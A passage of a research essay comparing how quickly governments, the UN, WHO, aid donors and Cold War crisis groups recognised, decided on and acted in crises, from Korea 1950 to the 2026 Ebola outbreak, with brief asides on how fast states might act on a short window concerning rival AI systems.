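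The Council was already in session, with Russia in the chair, when Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022. The next day, Russia vetoed a draft resolution against the invasion. On February 27, the Council referred the matter to the General Assembly by a procedural vote, which Russia could not veto. Security Council Report's *Security Council Statistics* calls this the first such referral in forty years. The Assembly condemned the invasion on March 2, but unlike the Council, it cannot impose sanctions or authorise force. Governments that wanted to arm Ukraine or punish Russia did so on their own authority, many of them within days.

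After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, and Israel went to war in Gaza, the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for humanitarian pauses on October 18. The Council passed a resolution calling for pauses on November 15. On March 25, 2024, it demanded an immediate ceasefire for the rest of Ramadan.

The table counts days from the attack or, for Rwanda, from the crash.

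| Crisis | First resolution or declaration | First military action under it or a later one |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | Same day | 10 days (American ground troops in battle) |
| Kuwait, 1990 | Same day | 168 days (air campaign) |
| NATO, 2001 | 1 day | About 4 weeks (surveillance aircraft) |
| Rwanda, 1994 | 15 days (cut the UN force) | 78 days (French troops) |
| Ukraine, 2022 | 6 days (General Assembly) | None |
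| Gaza, 2023 | 39 days | None by early December 2026 |
| Iran and the Gulf, 2026 | 11 days | None (veto after 38 days) |

These famous cases give no typical response time, but they suggest that a quick resolution is a poor predictor of quick action. The Council condemned the invasions of Korea and Kuwait equally fast, but the military response took about seventeen times as long in Kuwait. French forces moved within two days of authorisation in both Rwanda and Libya, because France already wanted to intervene and had the means.

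The embargo on Iraq bound every government within four days of the invasion, and customs officers and banks could begin enforcing it without waiting for troops to deploy. An order to disconnect data centres would be more like that embargo than like a peacekeeping mission, since governments could carry it out at home. The vote would be harder to win, however, because the leading AI developers are American and Chinese, and the order would probably need the consent of the United States and China, the two permanent members with the most to lose.

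### Regional organisations

If the Council is deadlocked, governments may turn to a smaller organisation. In *Time to React* (2014, reviewed by Michael Snyder in the Global Observatory), the political scientist Heidi Hardt compared 61 peace operations that four regional organisations carried out between 1991 and 2009. She measured the time from when the host government or the UN called for an intervention to when the operation began on the ground. The African Union was the fastest, at 3.8 months on average. The European Union was the slowest, at 6 months, despite having far more money and military equipment. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) and the Organization of American States came in between.

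Hardt interviewed 50 ambassadors and concluded that informal ties explained why some organisations responded faster than others. African Union ambassadors settled many of their disagreements in corridors and over dinner, often with people they considered friends, while European Union ambassadors went through a series of formal meetings. In one of Hardt's cases, Serbia threatened in 2008 to block the OSCE mission in Kosovo. The Serbian ambassador, who had become friends with other women ambassadors at a regular lunch, argued against her government's position until it changed.

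Snyder found the conclusions more persuasive than the methods. Hardt did not control for the kind of operation, though ambassadors can presumably approve a few civilian advisers more easily than an armed force. The book also leaves out the work of raising and moving troops after the decision, and it assumes that faster is better. Snyder asks whether an African Union battalion that arrives in record time without enough rifles is preferable to a better-equipped one that comes later.

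Four organisations are a very small sample for judging the effect of diplomatic culture, since they also differ in membership, money and the crises they face. The dataset also leaves out calls for help that never led to an operation, so all four averages may understate how long responses take. Still, friendship between negotiators could plausibly shorten decision time, and governments would have to build it before a crisis.

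### From mandate to troops

The UN has no army of its own. When the Council considers a mission, UN officials ask governments what they might contribute. Each government then has to approve its contribution, usually sign an agreement with the UN, and prepare and equip its troops. Either the government or the UN has to transport them. In *Only as fast as its troop contributors*, Lundgren, Oksamytna and Coleman (2021) measured how long troops took to arrive in 28 missions established between 1991 and 2015, counting from when the Council established each mission. They counted arrivals each month in groups of 100 troops from the same country.

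The median group took one month to reach the fastest missions, such as the one in Somalia, and more than a year to reach the one in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Most groups across all 28 missions arrived within a year, but a sizeable minority took longer. A single country's contingent could also arrive slowly. Egypt had nine soldiers in the UN mission in Sudan three months after the Council established it in 2005, and 98 after five months. In the seventh month, it sent 459 together.

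These times leave out some of the slowest and some of the fastest cases. Lundgren and colleagues could not include troops that a government had promised but never sent, because pledges to the UN are confidential, and they dropped groups that took more than three years. They also excluded troops already in the country under an earlier mission, who could start work for the UN almost at once.

Governments that needed parliament's approval to send troops abroad had a hazard rate of deployment about 26 per cent lower than those that did not, and their median time to deploy was six months instead of four. Norway's government can send troops on its own authority, while Sweden's needs parliament's approval for most current types of UN mission. Norwegian troops took four months on average to deploy, compared with more than a year for Swedish troops. That gap is much larger than the estimated effect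 of parliamentary approval, so something else probably slowed Sweden as well.

Governments' motives also affected how fast they deployed. Countries with refugees from the conflict had a 65 per cent higher hazard rate, meaning they tended to deploy sooner, perhaps because they wanted to stop more refugees from coming. Countries that spent less per soldier also tended to deploy faster. The UN pays every government the same amount for each soldier, $1,428 a month at the time of the study, which goes further in countries with lower costs per soldier. Pakistan deployed about twice as fast as South Africa, although their defence budgets were similar. A larger defence budget sped up deployment only in the first months of a mission.

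Peacekeeping missions in the 2000s and 2010s deployed more slowly than those in the 1990s, despite years of UN reforms meant to speed them up. We therefore shouldn't assume that international bodies are getting faster with practice.

The International Stabilization Force for Gaza is a recent example of a mandate going unused for a long time. The United States announced a peace plan on September 29, 2025, a ceasefire followed in October, and the Council authorised the force on November 17 by 13 votes to none. Washington hoped to deploy it as early as January 2026, according to Axios' *UN Security Council approves Trump plan for Gaza security force* (2025). But Israel and Hamas disagreed over whether Hamas would disarm and when Israeli troops would leave. Israel approved the force's entry in late July, according to Long War Journal's *Israel approves entry of International Stabilization Force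 into Gaza* (2026), but the troops did not go in. On November 29, 2026, Israel's security cabinet approved a smaller pilot deployment.

Four days later the force's commander, the American general Jasper Jeffers, said that up to 500 troops would enter within 60 days. Israel described their sole task as disarming Hamas, according to *US-backed peacekeeping force to enter Gaza within 60 days, commander says* (Cornwell, 2026), but the Council had also asked the force to secure borders, protect aid deliveries and train a new police force. If the first troops arrive on the last day of Jeffers's timetable, they will enter 441 days after the Council's vote. *Gaza stabilization force to deploy 500 troops in 60 days, commander says* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that Morocco, Kosovo and Albania had already signed agreements to send troops. Most of the delay therefore seems to have come from disputes over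 the terms of entry, which better military transport would not have settled.

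## Disease outbreaks and disaster relief

Response times are easier to measure for outbreaks and natural disasters than for wars, because these events happen often and people routinely record their dates. Clinics record when patients fell ill, laboratories date each sample, and seismographs time earthquakes to the second. The International Health Regulations, the treaty that covers outbreaks crossing borders, require a government to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency. Researchers can therefore compare hundreds of responses without relying on memoirs to establish when leaders became concerned.

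### The 7-1-7 target

In July 2021, public health experts proposed a target called 7-1-7. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics for detection*, a study from Liberia, describes its three time limits. Health workers should detect a suspected outbreak within 7 days of its emergence and notify the responsible authorities within 1 day of detecting it. Those authorities should complete a set of early actions, such as investigating and confirming the cause, within 7 days of being notified. A response can therefore take up to 15 days and still meet the target. The first 7 days begin when the first patient falls ill if the disease is new to the area, or when cases rise above a preset level if it is always present there.

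Two recent studies report how often countries meet the 7-1-7 target: *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Thailand) and *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics for effective detection* (Cambodia). Thailand recorded 1,435 events in eighteen months, nearly three times the number of international crises in a century of ICB data.

| | Thailand, 2024–25 | Cambodia, 2023–25 |
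|---|---|---|
| Events | 1,435 | 58 |
| Detection on time | 85% (median 0 days) | 62% (median 6 days) |
| Notification on time | 73% (median 0 days) | 88% (median under 1 day) |
| Early response on time | 83% (median 2 days) | 86% (median 1 day) |
| All three on time | 50% | 48% |

Officials usually met each target, but they missed at least one in about half of all events. Multiplying the shares of events that met each of the three targets gives 52 per cent for Thailand and 47 per cent for Cambodia, close to the actual shares that met all three. We would expect this if failures at one stage were largely unrelated to failures at the others. If so, fixing only the worst stage would help less than it seems. Even with perfect notification, Thailand's overall share would rise to about 71 per cent.

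In Cambodia, detection accounted for 62 per cent of the bottlenecks, mostly because patients were slow to seek care and private health workers did not know what to look for. Thailand had a similar problem with its most dangerous diseases. Officials reported 95 per cent of those events on time and responded on time to 99 per cent, but detected only 71 per cent on time. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection* lists ten events in South Sudan in which something helped detection. Well-trained health staff helped in eight and an electronic reporting system in one, so better software may not be the main remedy.

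All these percentages leave out outbreaks that nobody noticed, so they probably make detection look better than it is.

### From the first patient to an international emergency

WHO's Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern", which comes with recommendations that governments are free to ignore. Researchers can use the declaration as a fixed end-point for comparing outbreaks.

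In late December 2013, a small boy in the Guinean village of Meliandou fell ill with Ebola. Local health workers reported a cluster of deaths in January, but investigators suspected cholera. Guinea's health ministry issued an alert on March 13, 2014, and WHO's African office opened a file the same day. A French laboratory identified Ebola about a week later, and WHO announced the outbreak on March 23. Sierra Leone declared a state of emergency at the end of July and Liberia on August 6. WHO declared an international emergency on August 8, after more than 900 people had died.

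Help from abroad came even later. President Obama announced on September 16 that the United States would send about 3,000 troops. The first treatment unit the troops built in Liberia opened in November, when cases there were already falling. Most of the treatment units they built never treated an Ebola patient.

*Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* uses this outbreak to show that its three-stage model can produce data for comparing organisations. The measured decision time depends heavily on when recognition is taken to end. WHO took 138 days to decide on an emergency if it recognised the crisis when it announced the outbreak in March, but 19 days if it did so only on July 20, when an infected traveller reached Lagos. Internal emails later made public suggest that WHO recognised the crisis by early June, because senior officials were by then discussing a declaration,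 which some feared would antagonise the affected governments. On that reading, the decision took at least two months.

WHO moved faster on COVID-19. In its joint study with China, the earliest identified patient fell ill on December 8, 2019, although genetic evidence suggests the virus had already been spreading for some weeks. WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on December 31, and Taiwan began inspecting passengers from the city the same day. WHO's emergency committee of outside experts met on January 22 and 23 but could not agree on whether to recommend declaring an emergency. China locked down Wuhan on January 23, and WHO declared an emergency on January 30.

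Many governments then waited. Italy announced a national lockdown on March 9, 39 days after the declaration, and the United Kingdom announced one on March 23, 53 days after it. An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 called February 2020 a lost month.

WHO most recently declared an emergency on May 17, 2026, over an Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative of the one in West Africa. The outbreak had spread from the Democratic Republic of Congo to Uganda, and no approved vaccine or treatment existed, according to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The first known patient was a health worker who fell ill on April 24 (WHO, 2026). WHO received an alert on May 5, after an unknown illness had killed four health workers within four days. A provincial laboratory ran the standard Ebola test on 20 samples and found nothing, because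 that test cannot detect Bundibugyo virus. The national laboratory in Kinshasa identified the virus on May 15.

Two days later, the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency before convening the emergency committee. In remarks published by WHO (2026), he noted that no Director-General had done so before. The committee met on May 19 and agreed. According to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), detailed recommendations followed on May 22, including one to investigate every new alert within 24 hours.

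| | Ebola, 2014 | COVID-19 | Ebola, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known patient falls ill | December 26, 2013 | December 8, 2019 | April 24, 2026 |
| WHO hears of the illness | March 13, 2014 | December 31, 2019 | May 5, 2026 |
| WHO declares an emergency | August 8, 2014 | January 30, 2020 | May 17, 2026 |
| Days from first patient to WHO | 77 | 23 | 11 |
| Days from WHO hearing to declaration | 148 | 30 | 12 |

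The 11-day figure in the last column is almost certainly too low, because investigators kept finding earlier signs of the disease. By early June, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had put the first case at around April 1 (Think Global Health, *Charting Ebola Responses*, 2026). In August, WHO's Africa director said that genetic sequencing dated the start to February and that doctors had mistaken some early cases for malaria or typhoid (Semafor, *Ebola spread undetected for months, WHO says*, 2026). If the outbreak did begin in February, WHO heard of it 66 to 93 days later, about as late as in 2014.

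BEACON, an open-access surveillance programme, had reported signals from the region in the weeks before the declaration (Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann, 2026). By the time Congolese officials confirmed the outbreak, they had 246 suspected cases, about five times as many as when WHO announced the West African outbreak. The declaration came within two days of confirmation, but this could not make up for the months of undetected spread. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists 11,613 confirmed cases in the country by November 17, including 5,678 deaths.

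### Which governments moved first in the pandemic

COVID-19 made it possible to compare governments closely, because nearly all of them faced the same threat within weeks. One event-history analysis examined how long 186 countries took to adopt eleven kinds of measure, from school closures to debt relief, counting from WHO's emergency declaration on January 30, 2020. The hypothesis was that democracies would be slower to restrict people's freedom and faster to support them financially.

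They found almost no difference between democratic and authoritarian governments on either count. This held when they measured from each country's first confirmed case instead, and across 3,696 versions of the model. Authoritarian governments looked slower to issue stimulus packages in a simple comparison, but the gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for other differences between countries. The result differs from that of *Regimes, leaders, and lockdowns*, which found that democracies locked down sooner, but neither study supports the common belief that authoritarian governments act faster in an emergency.

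The researchers suggest that the pressure of the pandemic outweighed the usual effects of political institutions. Governments could also see what their neighbours were doing, and almost all closed schools within a few weeks of one another. If a government mainly copies others, its constitution will have little effect on when it acts.

Leaders' personalities may have mattered more. *Crisis Leadership in the Time of Covid* (Oktay, 2025) compared the measured traits of 32 European leaders with the dates of their governments' restrictions. Leaders who were highly self-confident or tended to challenge constraints were significantly slower to act, while those who were open to information were faster. A need for power and a tendency towards complex thinking also slowed governments, but these effects faded as countries copied one another's policies. With only 32 leaders, it is hard to separate the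 effects of personality from those of other differences between countries, so I would treat these findings as leads for further work.

### Donors that follow their competitors

Researchers can trace this copying day by day in disaster relief. In *The Speed of Aid*, Fuchs and Siewers (2025) studied 43 donor countries and 516 emergencies that followed earthquakes, floods, storms, landslides and eruptions between 2000 and 2022. They counted the days from the start of each disaster to each donor's first aid commitment, with the day the disaster began as day 1, as in the ICB data.

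Japan took 15 days on average to commit aid, and the United States took 21. Donors committed aid almost 12 days sooner after earthquakes than after floods, even when the death toll and the recipient's wealth were similar. They also moved faster after the deadliest disasters, with about 5 per cent of commitments coming after day 50, compared with at least 19 per cent in less deadly disasters.

These averages cover only donors that committed something within 180 days. The data contain about 3,500 first commitments out of some 22,000 possible pairings of donor and emergency, so in about five out of six pairings the donor committed nothing in that time. The averages also leave out the time between commitment and delivery, because delivery dates were available for only 7 per cent of the sample.

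On an average day, a donor that had not yet given aid had a less than 1 per cent chance of starting. That chance rose by about 0.3 percentage points for each other donor that had made its first commitment in the previous three days. If the other donor sold the same kinds of goods to the stricken country, the increase was as much as 1.2 points, which more than doubled the chance. Fuchs and Siewers conclude that governments hurry to give aid when a commercial rival has begun to help, because they want to protect their export markets.

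To test whether donors were simply reacting separately to the same news, Fuchs and Siewers compared donors on the same day after the same disaster, so that news reaching all of them equally could not explain the difference. They also found no sign that donors responded to commitments that rivals had not yet made. The competition appeared mainly in aid paid directly to governments and after disasters of medium severity. After the worst disasters, public scrutiny may leave donors less room to pursue commercial aims.

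Rivalry between governments could similarly speed up action on an opening between AI systems. But one government would have to move first, and an opening of a few hours might close before the others followed.

### Whether practice has shortened response times

WHO has not become steadily faster at declaring international emergencies. It declared its first in April 2009, two days after laboratories had linked an outbreak in Mexico to a new influenza virus. Critics later accused it of overreacting, which may have made officials more cautious about Ebola in 2014. In the Congolese Ebola outbreak that began in 2018, WHO's emergency committee declined three times to recommend a declaration, and WHO made one 350 days after the outbreak became public. In 2026 it declared an emergency two days after the outbreak was confirmed. Differences in how officials weighed the drawbacks of a declaration seem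 to explain the variation in speed better than experience does.

Practice has helped more with familiar tasks than with new ones. In December 2025, the Democratic Republic of Congo ended a 64-case Ebola outbreak less than three months after declaring it. That outbreak involved the better-known species of the virus, for which the country had working tests and a vaccine. Five months later, after sixteen earlier Ebola outbreaks in the country, Congolese health workers faced a species their standard test could not detect.

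Uganda, which has also fought Ebola several times, did better in 2026. It declared its outbreak on May 15, the day its laboratory confirmed the first case, and a doctor on its national emergency team left for Kampala that night. WHO Africa's *Ready when the call comes* (2026) credits Uganda with cutting its emergency response time from weeks to hours. WHO supports Uganda's response and has reason to publicise success, but its emergency committee also praised the result. By late August, Uganda had found no new cases since July 16, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Uganda also had an easier task, with far fewer cases and no war in the affected area.

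After responding slowly to a 2015 outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, South Korea changed its law so that regulators could approve diagnostic tests quickly in an emergency. The country thus decided in advance who could approve a test and on what evidence. In late January 2020, officials asked companies to develop a test for the new coronavirus, and regulators approved the first one about a week later.

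Such procedures have a drawback, according to *Time frames* (Eijking, 2026), a study of rapid-response mechanisms at WHO and the World Food Programme. Eijking argues that they shift authority from individual experts to standard procedures and infrastructure. They also favour large, uniform datasets over consultation among experts who might disagree, and draw experts from an organisation's existing pool instead of bringing in outsiders. This saves time, but it removes people who might have challenged a confident expert's wrong diagnosis.

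Eijking calls the argument speculative and does not count errors, so the size of this drawback is unknown. The 20 negative tests in Congo illustrate the danger, since a standard procedure quickly gave a misleading answer that a second laboratory had to correct. However, outside review can sometimes follow action, as in May 2026, when the emergency committee reviewed Tedros's declaration two days after it took effect. This saves time, but a committee may find it harder to oppose an emergency that WHO has already announced.

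## Cold War crisis groups, from tapes and minutes

For a few Cold War decisions, historians can tell to within about an hour when the government recognised a crisis, whereas it is hard to say when WHO recognised the 2014 Ebola outbreak as one. The US government has published its cables, many with their time of arrival, in the series *Foreign Relations of the United States*, and President Kennedy secretly taped many of his meetings. Times of day below are Washington time unless stated otherwise.

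### Korea, June 1950

North Korea invaded South Korea at 3 p.m. Washington time on Saturday, June 24, 1950 (4 a.m. Sunday in Korea). Border raids were common, so the American ambassador in Seoul, John Muccio, checked that this was a larger attack before he cabled home. His cable arrived at 9:26 p.m., nearly six and a half hours after the invasion began, according to the State Department's *The outbreak of hostilities in Korea*. Secretary of State Dean Acheson had telephoned President Truman in Missouri by 11 p.m., as he recalled in *Act of Aggression in Korea* (1950), a speech he gave later that week. Recognition therefore took about eight hours, and for most of that time the official report had not left Korea.

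Acheson's staff worked through the night on an appeal to the UN Security Council. The next afternoon, the Council called for North Korea to withdraw. The armed forces were calmer. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the services), flew to Norfolk on Sunday for a conference, as planned. Before leaving, he wrote to his colleagues that South Korea would not fall unless the Russians took part, according to the official history *JCS and National Policy*.

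Truman flew back and met his advisers at 7:45 p.m. on Sunday. He agreed to send weapons, move warships to Japan and let aircraft protect the evacuation of Americans, destroying North Korean tanks if necessary. But he wanted to wait for North Korea to defy the UN before doing more, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1950) for that evening. Several advisers doubted that the United States should send ground troops, and Louis Johnson, the defence secretary, opposed sending them.

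By Monday evening, Seoul was close to falling. Acheson had spent the afternoon drafting proposals, including air and naval attacks on North Korean forces south of the 38th parallel, the old border. The group met again at 9 p.m., and Truman approved the proposals within about an hour, 47 hours after he had heard of the invasion. American bombers attacked that night, Korean time, less than a day after the order, though bad weather limited the attacks.

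At the same meeting, General Lawton Collins, the head of the army, said that standing orders could have stopped the invasion. Truman agreed, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1950) for Monday. The United States had no plan for resisting an invasion of South Korea, according to Korean War Online's *The Communist Challenge*, a chapter of the US Army's official history. It did have a July 1949 plan for evacuating American civilians. The first ship sailed with nearly 700 people less than 37 hours after the attack, most of a day before Truman ordered the air and naval attacks. Evacuating civilians is a much easier decision than entering a war, so the comparison supports Collins only weakly.

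Truman took longer to commit ground troops. On Thursday, June 29, he allowed Douglas MacArthur, the American commander in Tokyo, to send some troops to hold a port and an airfield in the far south. MacArthur had just visited the front and concluded that only American infantry could hold it. He drafted a request on the flight home and landed shortly after 9 a.m. Washington time. The request, *The Commander in Chief, Far East (MacArthur) to the Secretary of State* (1950), did not reach Washington until about 11 p.m., and *JCS and National Policy* gives no reason for the delay of nearly 14 hours.

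Collins opened a teletype conference, a live exchange of typed messages, with Tokyo at around 4 a.m. on Friday. The Department of the Army's *Memorandum of Teletype Conference* (1950) records the exchange. Collins said a presidential decision would take several hours, and MacArthur replied that "a clear cut decision without delay is imperative". Collins then promised to ask at once. The secretary of the army telephoned Truman, and approval to send one regiment to the front reached Tokyo in less than an hour. Truman lifted the remaining limits on ground troops later that day, and American infantry fought their first battle on July 5.

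This decision came less than an hour after MacArthur objected, about six hours after the request reached Washington, 20 hours after MacArthur landed in Tokyo, and more than five days after Acheson first called Truman.

MacArthur began shipping ammunition to South Korea before Washington authorised it, and he ordered air attacks north of the 38th parallel about 24 hours before Washington allowed them. Measured from Washington's decision to MacArthur's order, the implementation time for the air attacks was minus one day. He saved time by exceeding his orders, but he risked widening a war that Truman was trying to contain.

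### Cuba, October 1962

An American U-2 spy plane photographed western Cuba on the morning of Sunday, October 14. Analysts found Soviet medium-range missiles in the pictures on Monday afternoon, and the news reached McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, that evening. Bundy let Kennedy sleep, partly because a sudden night meeting might have alerted the press, and told him at about 8:45 on Tuesday morning. Kennedy therefore learned of the missiles two days after the flight, and about twelve hours of that delay came from Bundy's decision to wait.

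The government took about a month to recognise the crisis after the first missiles arrived in September, much longer than it then took to decide what to do. In an October 17 memorandum, included in the State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), John McCone, wrote that he had predicted the missiles in at least a dozen reports since early August.

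Kennedy's advisers first met at 11:50 a.m. on Tuesday. The CIA could not tell from the photographs whether any missile was ready to fire, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the record, October 16* (1962). Kennedy said the United States was certainly going to take the missiles out. After the meeting, the Pentagon was to study a quick air strike, possibly followed by an invasion, according to Naftali and Zelikow's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. The State Department was to work out how to act without losing allies.

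That evening Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, suggested a middle course, a blockade to keep further weapons out of Cuba. It would do nothing about the missiles already there, but it would give the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a chance to back down before anyone fired. An air strike might miss some of the missiles, would kill Soviet soldiers and could lead to an invasion. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, also compared a surprise attack on a small country to Pearl Harbor.

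By Thursday, new photographs had revealed sites for longer-range missiles. Near midnight, Kennedy dictated into his tape recorder that opinion had moved during the day from an air strike to a blockade. But on Friday morning the Joint Chiefs urged him to attack without warning, and Bundy also came out for a strike. The advisers divided into two teams and wrote out both plans in detail.

The National Security Council, the president's formal committee on defence and foreign policy, met on Saturday from 2:30 to 5:10 p.m., according to the John F. Kennedy Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962). Kennedy chose the blockade there and kept the air strike in reserve. On Sunday the general who would have led the strike told him that it was not certain to destroy every missile, and Kennedy confirmed the blockade.

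Kennedy announced the blockade on television at 7 p.m. on Monday, October 22, calling it a quarantine because a blockade is traditionally an act of war. It took effect at 10 a.m. on Wednesday. If Saturday's meeting is counted as the point of decision, Kennedy decided four days and eight hours after Bundy told him about the missiles. Putting the decision into effect took another three days and 17 hours, while officials wrote the speech, moved ships and informed allies. The missiles were still in Cuba, and Khrushchev did not agree to remove them until October 28.

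### Messages between Moscow and Washington

Slow communications used up some of those last days. On October 26, Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter offering to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The American embassy in Moscow received it at 9:43 a.m. Washington time, but staff had to translate, encode and telegraph it in parts, and the last part reached Washington nearly twelve hours later. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, sent his reports by commercial telegraph and had to wait for a messenger on a bicycle to collect them.

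Khrushchev avoided the delay by broadcasting his next messages on Moscow radio. On Saturday, October 27, he also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey, and the White House heard of it within minutes. Kennedy sent a written reply about ten hours later, at 8:05 p.m., and Khrushchev accepted by radio at 9 a.m. the next day. Broadcasting saved time, but making the demand about Turkey public made it harder for either leader to bargain over it.

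In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the "hotline", which opened on August 30. They chose text over speech because written messages give both sides time to translate accurately and think before answering. Messages now arrived faster, but leaders still needed time to decide what to say, and they did not always use the hotline.

### The alert of October 1973

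In October 1973, Israel and Egypt kept fighting after the Security Council called for a ceasefire, and Israeli forces surrounded an Egyptian army. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, protested over the hotline, according to documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. His most threatening message came instead in a letter that Dobrynin read over the telephone to Henry Kissinger, then both secretary of state and national security adviser, at about 9:35 p.m. on October 24. In it, Brezhnev proposed that American and Soviet troops enforce the ceasefire together, and warned that the Soviet Union might otherwise act alone.

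Kissinger met the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, in the White House Situation Room at about 10:40 p.m. The others present were CIA director William Colby; Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs; White House chief of staff Alexander Haig; and two of Kissinger's aides, Brent Scowcroft and Jonathan Howe. At 11:41 p.m., about an hour into the meeting and just over two hours after Dobrynin's call, Moorer ordered American forces around the world to DEFCON 3, the middle of five readiness levels. The group then drafted a reply in President Nixon's name, which reached Dobrynin at about 5:40 a.m.

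Nixon was not in the room. Mosaic's *Newly Translated Documents Reveal the Extent of the Soviet Union's Escalation* (2018) describes him as indisposed, in the middle of the Watergate scandal, and says the officials decided jointly. In memoirs quoted by the Nixon Foundation (2014), Nixon wrote that Haig told him of the letter and that he asked Haig and Kissinger to plan a firm reaction. Haig spoke for Nixon that night. People still dispute how much Nixon knew, but the officials settled the details without him. A researcher who counted only the president's own decisions might find none that night.

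Historians also dispute whether this speed was useful. The Soviet Union sent no combat troops, and the next day the Security Council set up a UN force without soldiers from any permanent member. Mosaic presents Brezhnev as trying to exploit Watergate to win the war for the Arab side, which makes the alert look necessary. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the Kremlin's meetings, later recalled that the leaders had not planned to send an army and that the alert astonished them. If Israelyan is right, the group responded quickly to a threat it had overestimated. After the alert, Brezhnev's messages still went by the slower route. In *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger*, Dobrynin (1973) describes urgently passing a reply to Nixon through Kissinger on October 25.

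The table measures recognition time from the North Korean attack, the U-2 flight or Dobrynin's call until the president, or Kissinger in 1973, heard the news.

| Decision | Recognition time | Decision time | Implementation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea: air and naval attacks | 8 hours | 47 hours | Under a day (first raids) |
| Korea: infantry at the front | 8 hours | 5 days 6 hours | About 4½ days (first battle) |
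| Cuba: quarantine | 2 days | 4 days 8 hours | 3 days 17 hours |
| 1973: worldwide alert | Minutes | 2 hours | A few hours |

### Gaps in the records

These records are detailed but have gaps. The Joint Chiefs kept no notes of Truman's two evening meetings, and a senator later complained to Bradley that this would leave historians unable to explain how the war began. Philip Jessup of the State Department took minutes, but they cover more than three hours on Sunday in only a few pages.

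The tapes from the first day of the Cuban missile crisis fill 87 pages of transcript, and the foreword to the John F. Kennedy Library's *Cuban Missile Crisis Meetings* (1962) warns that all such transcripts are imperfect. Kennedy's advisers also argued for many hours at the State Department, where he had no microphones. The tapes are therefore better evidence of what people thought before and after they changed their minds than of why they changed them.

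Secrecy affects the 1973 records most. The Ford Library's *Kissinger, Schlesinger, Moorer, Colby* (1973) is an eight-page record from the day of Brezhnev's letter. Archivists withheld it on national security grounds and later released a censored version. According to the National Security Archive, the US Air Force blacked out the fact of the alert in a history it released in 2009, although historians and journalists had long known about the alert.

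Even with complete records of these three famous crises, we would not know how often a government decides within two hours. All three presidents commanded forces that were already near the scene, which few governments could count on. The largest gap is that we don't know what the same people would have done with less time, because there is no shorter version of Kennedy's meetings to compare.

### Whether deliberation fills the time available

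Kennedy's group took six days, from Tuesday to the following Monday, to decide how to respond to the missiles in Cuba. One explanation is that it had this long because the Soviet government did not know that Kennedy had found the missiles, so he could choose when to reveal the discovery. He protected the secret by keeping to his public schedule, including a formal lunch on the first day. On Thursday he met Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, and did not mention the missiles. By the weekend, reporters had most of the story, and Kennedy had to ask newspapers to hold it until he spoke.

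This explanation is partly right. Nothing forced the group to decide on Wednesday, and the speech came just before the secret would have come out. But Kennedy chose the blockade on Saturday, so about two of the six days went to preparing the announcement. The earlier days also produced information that the group could not have gained by arguing faster, such as the photographs of the additional sites.

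The same people worked faster once the crisis was public. On October 27, they answered Khrushchev's new demand in ten hours, on a day when Soviet forces also shot down a U-2 over Cuba. Truman approved the use of a regiment in under an hour, after Collins had predicted several hours, which also suggests that leaders decide faster under pressure. But Truman's decision and the 1973 alert were easier, because Truman had accepted a limited use of ground troops the previous evening and the officials who ordered the alert could cancel it. Neither case proves that Kennedy could have settled on a quarantine in an hour or two.

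Kennedy took four days, which shows that a president and his advisers can make such a decision in that time, but not that they need that long. Such times reflect how long people thought they had. Treating them as the fastest possible would make governments look too slow to act on openings of a day or two between rival AI systems.

Robert Kennedy took the opposing view in *Thirteen Days* (1969), arguing that the group would have chosen a much riskier course if it had had to decide within 24 hours. President Kennedy had said much the same in a television interview in December 1962. They presumably meant an air strike, which most of the group favoured on Tuesday morning. The Americans did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had dozens of nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, so a strike followed by an invasion could have started a nuclear war.

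The tapes from the first day make the Kennedys' view plausible, though there are reasons to doubt that a strike was certain. Both brothers had an interest in presenting their long deliberation as wise. By Tuesday evening McNamara had proposed a blockade, and the president would have had some time to reconsider an early order to attack while the air force prepared. If the Kennedys were right, the useful measure is how long a group needs to find and test an option better than its first idea. When an opening lasts only a few hours, officials would probably have to use an option that someone had already worked out.

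The Soviet decisions on Hungary in 1956 show that acting quickly and taking more time can both turn out badly. On the evening of October 23, fighting broke out in Budapest after a large demonstration for reform. The Presidium, the Soviet Communist Party's highest body, decided that night to send troops, although one member, Anastas Mikoyan, wanted to try political measures first. Soviet tanks were able to enter the city before dawn because commanders had written a plan in July for restoring order in Hungary. But the plan had not prepared the troops for an armed uprising, and their arrival made the revolt grow.

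A Soviet official, Vladimir Malin, took notes as the Presidium reconsidered its intervention in Hungary. On October 30 its members agreed to withdraw the troops and negotiate. The next day they reversed themselves and chose a full-scale invasion, which began at dawn on November 4. They feared losing Hungary and worried that a withdrawal would look weak just as Britain and France were attacking Egypt. More time had moved opinion in Kennedy's group away from force, whereas one extra day moved the Presidium back toward it. A researcher would therefore record either a decision to withdraw after seven days or a decision to invade after eight, depending on which day they stopped counting.

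## From intelligence warning to political action before surprise attacks

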